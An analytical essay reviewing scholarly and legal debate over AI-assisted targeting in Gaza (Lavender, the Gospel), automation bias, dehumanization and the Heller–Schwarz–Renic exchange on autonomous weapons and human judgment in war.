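None of these experiments reproduces months of work on a real system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people make more of these errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. A system that is right nine times in ten might therefore get less scrutiny than a less accurate one. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide, and think its use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

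Participants who thought the robot was intelligent reversed their answers more often, which Holbrook and colleagues interpreted as trust in its competence more than deference to authority. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that an adviser was well tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was unfinished. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference.

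In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested whether moral advice changes people's decisions. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. They then considered an imaginary war in which six million soldiers would die if every civilian was saved, and four million civilians would die if every soldier was saved. They could also choose one of three compromises. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 with a human.

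The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again. At each stage, no more than 8% explained their choice by saying they were following the adviser. Some said they did not trust a computer's morals. The study had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, so some cadets may simply have reconsidered. Still, the robot changed about as many people's answers as the human did, and those people apparently did not feel they had obeyed it.

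Deference to software thus looks more like trust in an expert than obedience to a superior. It can be just as dangerous, but the remedy differs. Showing an analyst the system's mistakes might weaken his trust in it, but would do little to sway an analyst who is following orders.

Kelman's theory fits the reports from Gaza best in the parts that Renic and Schwarz changed least. According to +972's sources, the army told officers they could adopt Lavender's output without examining it. This is authorization in Kelman's original sense, with human commanders as the authority. Kahn and colleagues make the related point that if staff are instructed, as a matter of procedure, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior commanders and not an operator's bias.

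### From individual operators to a wider loss

Schwarz has since extended the argument beyond the people who approve strikes. *Devalued Humanity* (March 2024) draws on Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about Nazi mass murder and nuclear weapons. Anders thought that people can now make things whose effects they cannot imagine and so cannot feel responsible for. He also described "Promethean shame", the embarrassment people feel at being slower and less perfect than their own machines. Schwarz suggests that a society that measures people against machines comes to value human life less, and that this may help explain why the world tolerated the killing in Gaza.

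Schwarz follows the philosopher David Livingstone Smith in treating dehumanization as a way of thinking that exists before the violence starts, but she also writes that an AI system dehumanizes a person as soon as it identifies him as a target. Hospital software also turns people into data, yet doctors do not usually conclude that their patients are less than human. If dehumanization is an attitude, Schwarz needs to show that using targeting software changes how people think. Existing hostility is a rival explanation, and Renic and Schwarz themselves call the evidence of such hostility in Israel's response to 7 October "extensive".

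By 2025 Schwarz had extended her concern to moral philosophy, arguing in *On the new demise of ethics* that ethics has become a branch of calculation. Her main example is the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to let one person die to save five. She thinks military estimates of acceptable civilian deaths follow the same pattern. The victim becomes a set of data points, and the person doing the calculation becomes a working part of the system. She wants ethics to take time and leave questions open, and she thinks those who fight with AI should face heavier moral demands.

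Schwarz says counting the dead is not enough. Under a limit of 15 civilians per strike, an officer may know what his superiors will permit, but he still has to decide whether killing 14 is right. She does not say that armies should do without numbers altogether, and it is hard to see how they could, since a commander who refuses to estimate civilian deaths is hardly more humane than one who does.

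In 2026, Güneysu's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* drew on both Kelman and the joint article to argue that AI causes "moral deskilling", an idea from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Soldiers acquire virtues through practice, so if machines make the hard decisions, soldiers get less practice and their judgment decays. This goes further than Kelman's three processes, which could in principle stop when a person leaves the situation, because a lost skill might not return. Critics whom Güneysu cites reply that soldiers will become "differently skilled", or that the prediction is speculative.

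Güneysu's evidence from Gaza is weak. It includes soldiers who mocked the dead, and one who filmed a demolition as a birthday present for his two-year-old daughter. This conduct is cruel rather than dispassionate. Güneysu also does not show that these soldiers had worked with AI or lost any skill through it, and concedes that further research must establish how much of the dehumanization AI systems cause. To show deskilling, researchers would have to follow the same people over time. Tossell's cadets worked with their advisers for three months, but the researchers measured their moral choices only at the end.

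Renic makes more practical recommendations. Writing about decisions to go to war, he recommends keeping some "slack" in the process so that people have time to weigh political, legal and moral considerations. He also wants tests to find the point at which human control fails, and he counts the inclination to reason ethically as part of control. An army could test its targeting staff by mixing files it knows to be wrong with real ones and raising the daily workload. It would ensure that the false files could not lead to strikes. If routinization works as Renic and Schwarz think, officers will catch fewer of the bad files as the pace increases, even if they spend the same amount of time on each file.

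## The case for AI targeting and where the two sides part

Some lawyers who know military targeting well think that systems like the Gospel and Lavender could protect civilians. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, goes furthest in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). An attacker must take feasible steps to check that a target is military, and Schmitt thinks an army that has such software but does not use it might, in some circumstances, be breaking that rule.

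An army with as much surveillance as Israel's collects more than its analysts can read. Some strikes go wrong because the right person never saw a report that should have stopped them. Software can gather everything the army knows about a building and update it faster than a person could, leaving analysts more time to think. It may also show which part of the building fighters use, so planners can choose a weapon that spares the rest.

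Schmitt thinks critics take the 20-second review out of context, because other people check the target afterwards. But he also says the time needed depends on the target. An analyst can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but verifying a suspected fighter who is not fighting at the time takes far more effort. A man whom Lavender has marked and who is at home with his family is much more like the suspected fighter.

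Schmitt assesses how an army could use these systems and does not defend Israel's use of them. He says he has no first-hand knowledge of the IDF's practice, and he calls reports that analysts accepted whatever the software produced "especially troubling". He also accepts the IDF's description of Lavender as a database that analysts search for information about a suspect, whereas the officers say the software found the suspects. If they are right, Lavender could introduce mistakes as well as prevent them, and Schmitt's argument about overlooked reports addresses only part of what Lavender did.

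Tal Mimran, the former IDF legal adviser, and the researcher Gal Dahan base their argument more on procedure. Their *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (April 2024) places Lavender at an early, intelligence-gathering stage. An intelligence officer's proposal then goes to a "target room", where legal advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers review it and sometimes reject it.

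They too have reservations. They call the reports about Lavender "alarming" if accurate, and they accept that officers will find it hard to avoid automation bias during intense fighting. They want a ban on AI systems that make targeting decisions without human input, and they want staff in the target room to check every target "without exceptions". Following this advice would address several of Renic and Schwarz's complaints.

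The two sides differ more in how they regard people. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (February 2024), Mimran, Dahan and two colleagues wrote that talk of "mass assassinations" rested on misunderstandings of armies and AI. They thought it unrealistic to glorify human qualities as a counterweight to "demonized machines". But they also warned that the speed and volume of AI-assisted decisions strain people's ability to check them. Mimran still insists on a human in the loop in *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War* (2026).

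### Could the lawyers keep up?

A target room protects civilians only if the people in it have enough time and information. Christopher Elliott, the war crimes researcher who wrote the Opinio Juris article on the conflicting accounts, tried to estimate how much time they had. The Israeli Air Force said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran estimated that the command responsible for Gaza had no more than about 50 lawyers, working in rotation. Elliott guessed that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time and thought it implausible that so few could do it diligently.

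At that pace, ten lawyers would have just under 17 minutes for each target, and 25 lawyers about 42 minutes. Neither is absurd if someone else has prepared the file well, and Elliott accepts that the army had probably validated some targets before the war.

The lawyers' access to intelligence matters more, because they cannot catch a case of mistaken identity unless they examine the intelligence behind the file. Mimran and Dahan say that legal advisers verify the facts, but they do not say how much of that intelligence the advisers see.

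Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in the comments that not every target needs a lawyer's review, because armies train commanders to apply the law themselves. He also criticised Elliott for relying on anonymous sources to support such grave accusations. Yet Cox wrote that in thousands of reviews he had very often found problems a non-specialist would have missed, and that raising them had several times prevented civilian casualties. His experience is good evidence that legal review works, which is a reason to worry about any strike that went ahead without it.

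### Soldiers and machines

A more ambitious defence of machines in war concerns autonomous weapons, not software like the Gospel. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his fear and anger. He cites decades of psychological research to show that real people do none of this reliably, least of all in combat.

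He also argues that autonomous weapons don't decide anything but follow rules that people have set. Militaries have long used weapons that attack a class of targets instead of a particular one. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range after a helicopter fires it.

Schwarz and Renic replied in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, which the Harvard National Security Journal published online in 2025. They say no critic they know of thinks soldiers are intrinsically good. It matters to them that a soldier, however flawed, understands what it means to kill someone, even if he fires into an area without knowing who is there. They think the torpedo is a poor precedent for AI that identifies targets by much broader criteria.

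They also doubt that the machines would perform as well as Heller expects. They borrow the systems theorist Stafford Beer's rule that "the purpose of a system is what it does" and argue that we should judge autonomous weapons by how they perform in war rather than how they are meant to perform. Developers often train and test them on limited or unsuitable data, and computer vision can fail in bad weather or when an object appears at an unfamiliar angle.

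Schwarz and Renic particularly distrust figures from vendors. Heller had cited 94.78% accuracy in object recognition, which came from a company's own material, and a detector that could identify weapons with "nearly 95%" certainty. The second figure came from a promotional video for a product designed to find concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls.

Even a genuine 95% accuracy rate would tell us little unless we knew how many of the people in view were armed. Suppose that one man in 100 on a street is armed, and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of armed men and 95% of unarmed men. Out of 10,000 men, it would flag 95 of the 100 who are armed, but also 495 of the 9,900 who are not. About five in six of the men it flagged would be unarmed. A soldier with the same accuracy would do just as badly, so this does not refute Heller.

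In his 2025 rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller agrees that we should be sceptical of corporate claims. He argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it shows that the weapon obeys the law at least as well as soldiers would, so machines need not reach any fixed standard. He thinks machines may soon pass this test at sea and in the air, but in close fighting in dense cities that could take decades, and they may never pass. His test therefore gives little support to using them in street fighting in Gaza.

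Heller still thinks machines are more likely to improve than soldiers. An army can train a machine on far more situations than a person could experience, and no exercise can give a soldier a realistic fear of death. These are sensible reasons to expect progress, but they do not show how much there will be.

### People working with machines

The journal also published a reply by Marta Bo, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that it is a mistake to compare soldiers with machines when armies mostly combine them. People choose the training data and the labels, and the software then influences other people's choices. Bo uses the Gospel and Lavender as examples, and thinks their speed and scale give them even more potential for error than autonomous weapons have. Scharf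 and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, similarly note that UN expert groups have focused on fully autonomous weapons while armies already use decision-support tools.

Bo also worries about who answers for mistakes. A soldier who attacks civilians through an honest mistake generally commits no war crime, and Heller argues that machines need not widen this gap in accountability. Bo replies that we should not accept the gap at all. She warns that courts might blame the nearest operator, as happened to pilots in some air accidents even though automated systems had taken over much of the control. She expects the law to give more weight to whether people could have foreseen the risk and whether they failed to supervise the system.

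Heller discusses the Gospel and Lavender in response to Bo, not to Schwarz and Renic. He agrees that Israel's reliance on these systems is a significant cause for concern. But if such software helps soldiers identify lawful targets more accurately, he says, it enables them to make choices rather than hampering them. Only evidence can show whether it helps or hampers. He adds that automation bias is a problem only when the machine's recommendation is wrong, and that when the recommendation is right, the danger is that a person will ignore it.

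That is true, but it does not help an officer who cannot tell which recommendations are wrong. Heller concludes that we want people in the loop only if we cannot trust the machine. This is too simple for a system that is right nine times in ten, as Lavender reportedly was. A reviewer improves its accuracy only if he rejects a larger share of the wrong names than of the right ones.

### One strike or the whole campaign?

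Heller asks whether, in a particular kind of fighting, a machine would obey the law as well as a soldier. Renic and Schwarz's essay on the Gospel is about how many people an army attacks and how broadly it defines its enemy. A system could obey the law as well as a soldier in that kind of fighting and still be used to attack many people under a broad definition of the enemy.

Suppose an officer receives 100 names, ten of them wrong, and rejects half the list at random. Fifty names remain, five of them wrong. The error rate is still 10%, so his review has not improved accuracy, but five people who would have been attacked by mistake are safe. He has also spared 45 militants, which his commanders would regard as a drawback.

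An army could fairly easily collect evidence about single targets by giving analysts test files and letting them use the software on only half. Evidence about campaigns is harder to find because no two wars are alike. Researchers could still check whether several armies that acquired such software began attacking kinds of people they had previously left alone.

No experiment can settle which of the two measures to use. But Heller says he wants war to cause as few civilian casualties as possible, and anyone with that aim should count the casualties of the whole campaign. He already accepts a similar argument about going to war. The objection to autonomous weapons that he finds most persuasive is that, by reducing casualties, they would make it easier for democracies to start wars. If reducing casualties can lead to more wars, it can also lead to more strikes within a war. Renic and Schwarz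 have the better argument here, although it does not show that the software has this effect in every army.

### Could better results ever justify it?

Heller asks what the moral argument against using machines would be if they killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Schwarz and Renic answer that killing has a moral meaning that only people can understand, so machines must not choose targets. They think it makes no sense to judge people and machines by the same standard of effectiveness.

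Counting casualties cannot settle the disagreement, because the two sides dispute whether casualties are all that matters. Examples can still test each position. Suppose soldiers taking a hill would kill ten villagers by mistake, and a machine would kill only five of them. It is hard to see what we could say to the other five to justify sending the soldiers.

On the other side, states already prohibit some methods of war regardless of whether they would do less harm in a particular battle. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare, even though it may kill fewer people than grenades. But one of the main reasons for this rule is the fear that tear gas would lead to the use of deadlier gases. That fear concerns results, so the example gives only limited support to an objection of principle.

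Like the argument of *Crimes of Dispassion*, this objection applies to the Gospel and Lavender only if the officers who approved strikes in practice left the choice to the software. Records of their reviews would help show whether they did.

### Does the law require human understanding?

According to Heller, much of the law of war depends on what a soldier can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no intention of fighting. A soldier who wants to surrender hasn't done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Telling a tank from a pickup truck is a matter of object recognition, whether a person or a machine does it. Heller thinks the rules are simple for good reason, since people are very bad at reading one another's intentions. But he accepts that some situations call for human judgment, such as when two boys are playing with toy guns.

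Schwarz and Renic reply that he separates the letter of the law from its ethos. They think the law assumes human agents, who make mistakes but can understand what they are doing and take responsibility for it. Bo adds that the duties to distinguish civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm require judgments about context. Mimran and Dahan, who defend the Israeli procedures, partly agree with the critics on this point. They note that the law judges an attack by what a reasonable military commander would do, which they take to mean a human commander.

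Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue that even strict compliance with the law could bring autonomous weapons into conflict with its humanitarian ethos. A soldier might spare an enemy whom the law allows him to kill, but a machine with orders to attack every lawful target would not. Heller doubts that such mercy makes war more humane overall. He argues that sparing a lawful target can have bad consequences, and that soldiers who feel compassion also feel anger and fear.

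Heller's examples suit a tank battle much better than they suit the reported use of Lavender. Lavender reportedly picked out men from surveillance data, not from uniforms that an analyst could check. Inferring from such data that someone secretly belongs to an armed group is a different task from recognizing an object such as a white flag, so even if Heller is entirely right about white flags, that is little evidence about Lavender.

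Researchers could test part of this dispute by comparing how soldiers and machines classify people in the same footage as fighting, surrendering or wounded. They could not test whether the law requires an attacker to understand what he is doing, because that is a question of legal interpretation. The relevant evidence is treaties, court rulings and state practice, and states could settle the question with a new treaty.

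### Can either side be proved wrong?

Heller ends his rejoinder by claiming that his position is falsifiable and that those of Schwarz, Renic and Bo are not. He says they regard humans as inherently superior to machines "now and forever".

This is unfair to half of Schwarz and Renic's argument. They say that machines should not choose whom to kill, and also that autonomous weapons would be a flawed solution even if only results mattered. Evidence could refute the second claim. They call it an open question whether engineers will solve the technical problems, and they expect better data and hardware to ease some of them. Evidence could refute neither their moral principle nor Heller's view that casualties should decide the matter.

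Heller does have a fair complaint, though. If autonomous weapons outperformed soldiers in every trial, Schwarz and Renic would lose their argument about results but could keep their conclusion. Heller suggests that the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who also criticises these weapons, would change his mind in that case. Schwarz and Renic do not say whether they would. The journal closed the exchange with Heller's rejoinder, so they had no chance to reply to it there.

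Heller's own prediction is also hard to refute. In 2023 he wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons obeyed the law better than soldiers, but he gave no date, so no failure can disprove it. By 2025 he was calling this outcome possible but not certain.

His test for a particular weapon in a particular situation is easier to check, but it needs error figures for both humans and the machine. Bo says that such figures are lacking for targeting decisions. Heller points to laboratory studies, statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot, and cases of misidentification in Iraq and Afghanistan. Shooting accuracy is of little use here, because a soldier can hit the person he aims at and still have the wrong person. The misidentification cases are more relevant, but a fair test of Lavender would need misidentification figures for Israeli analysts working with and without it,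 which only the IDF could supply.
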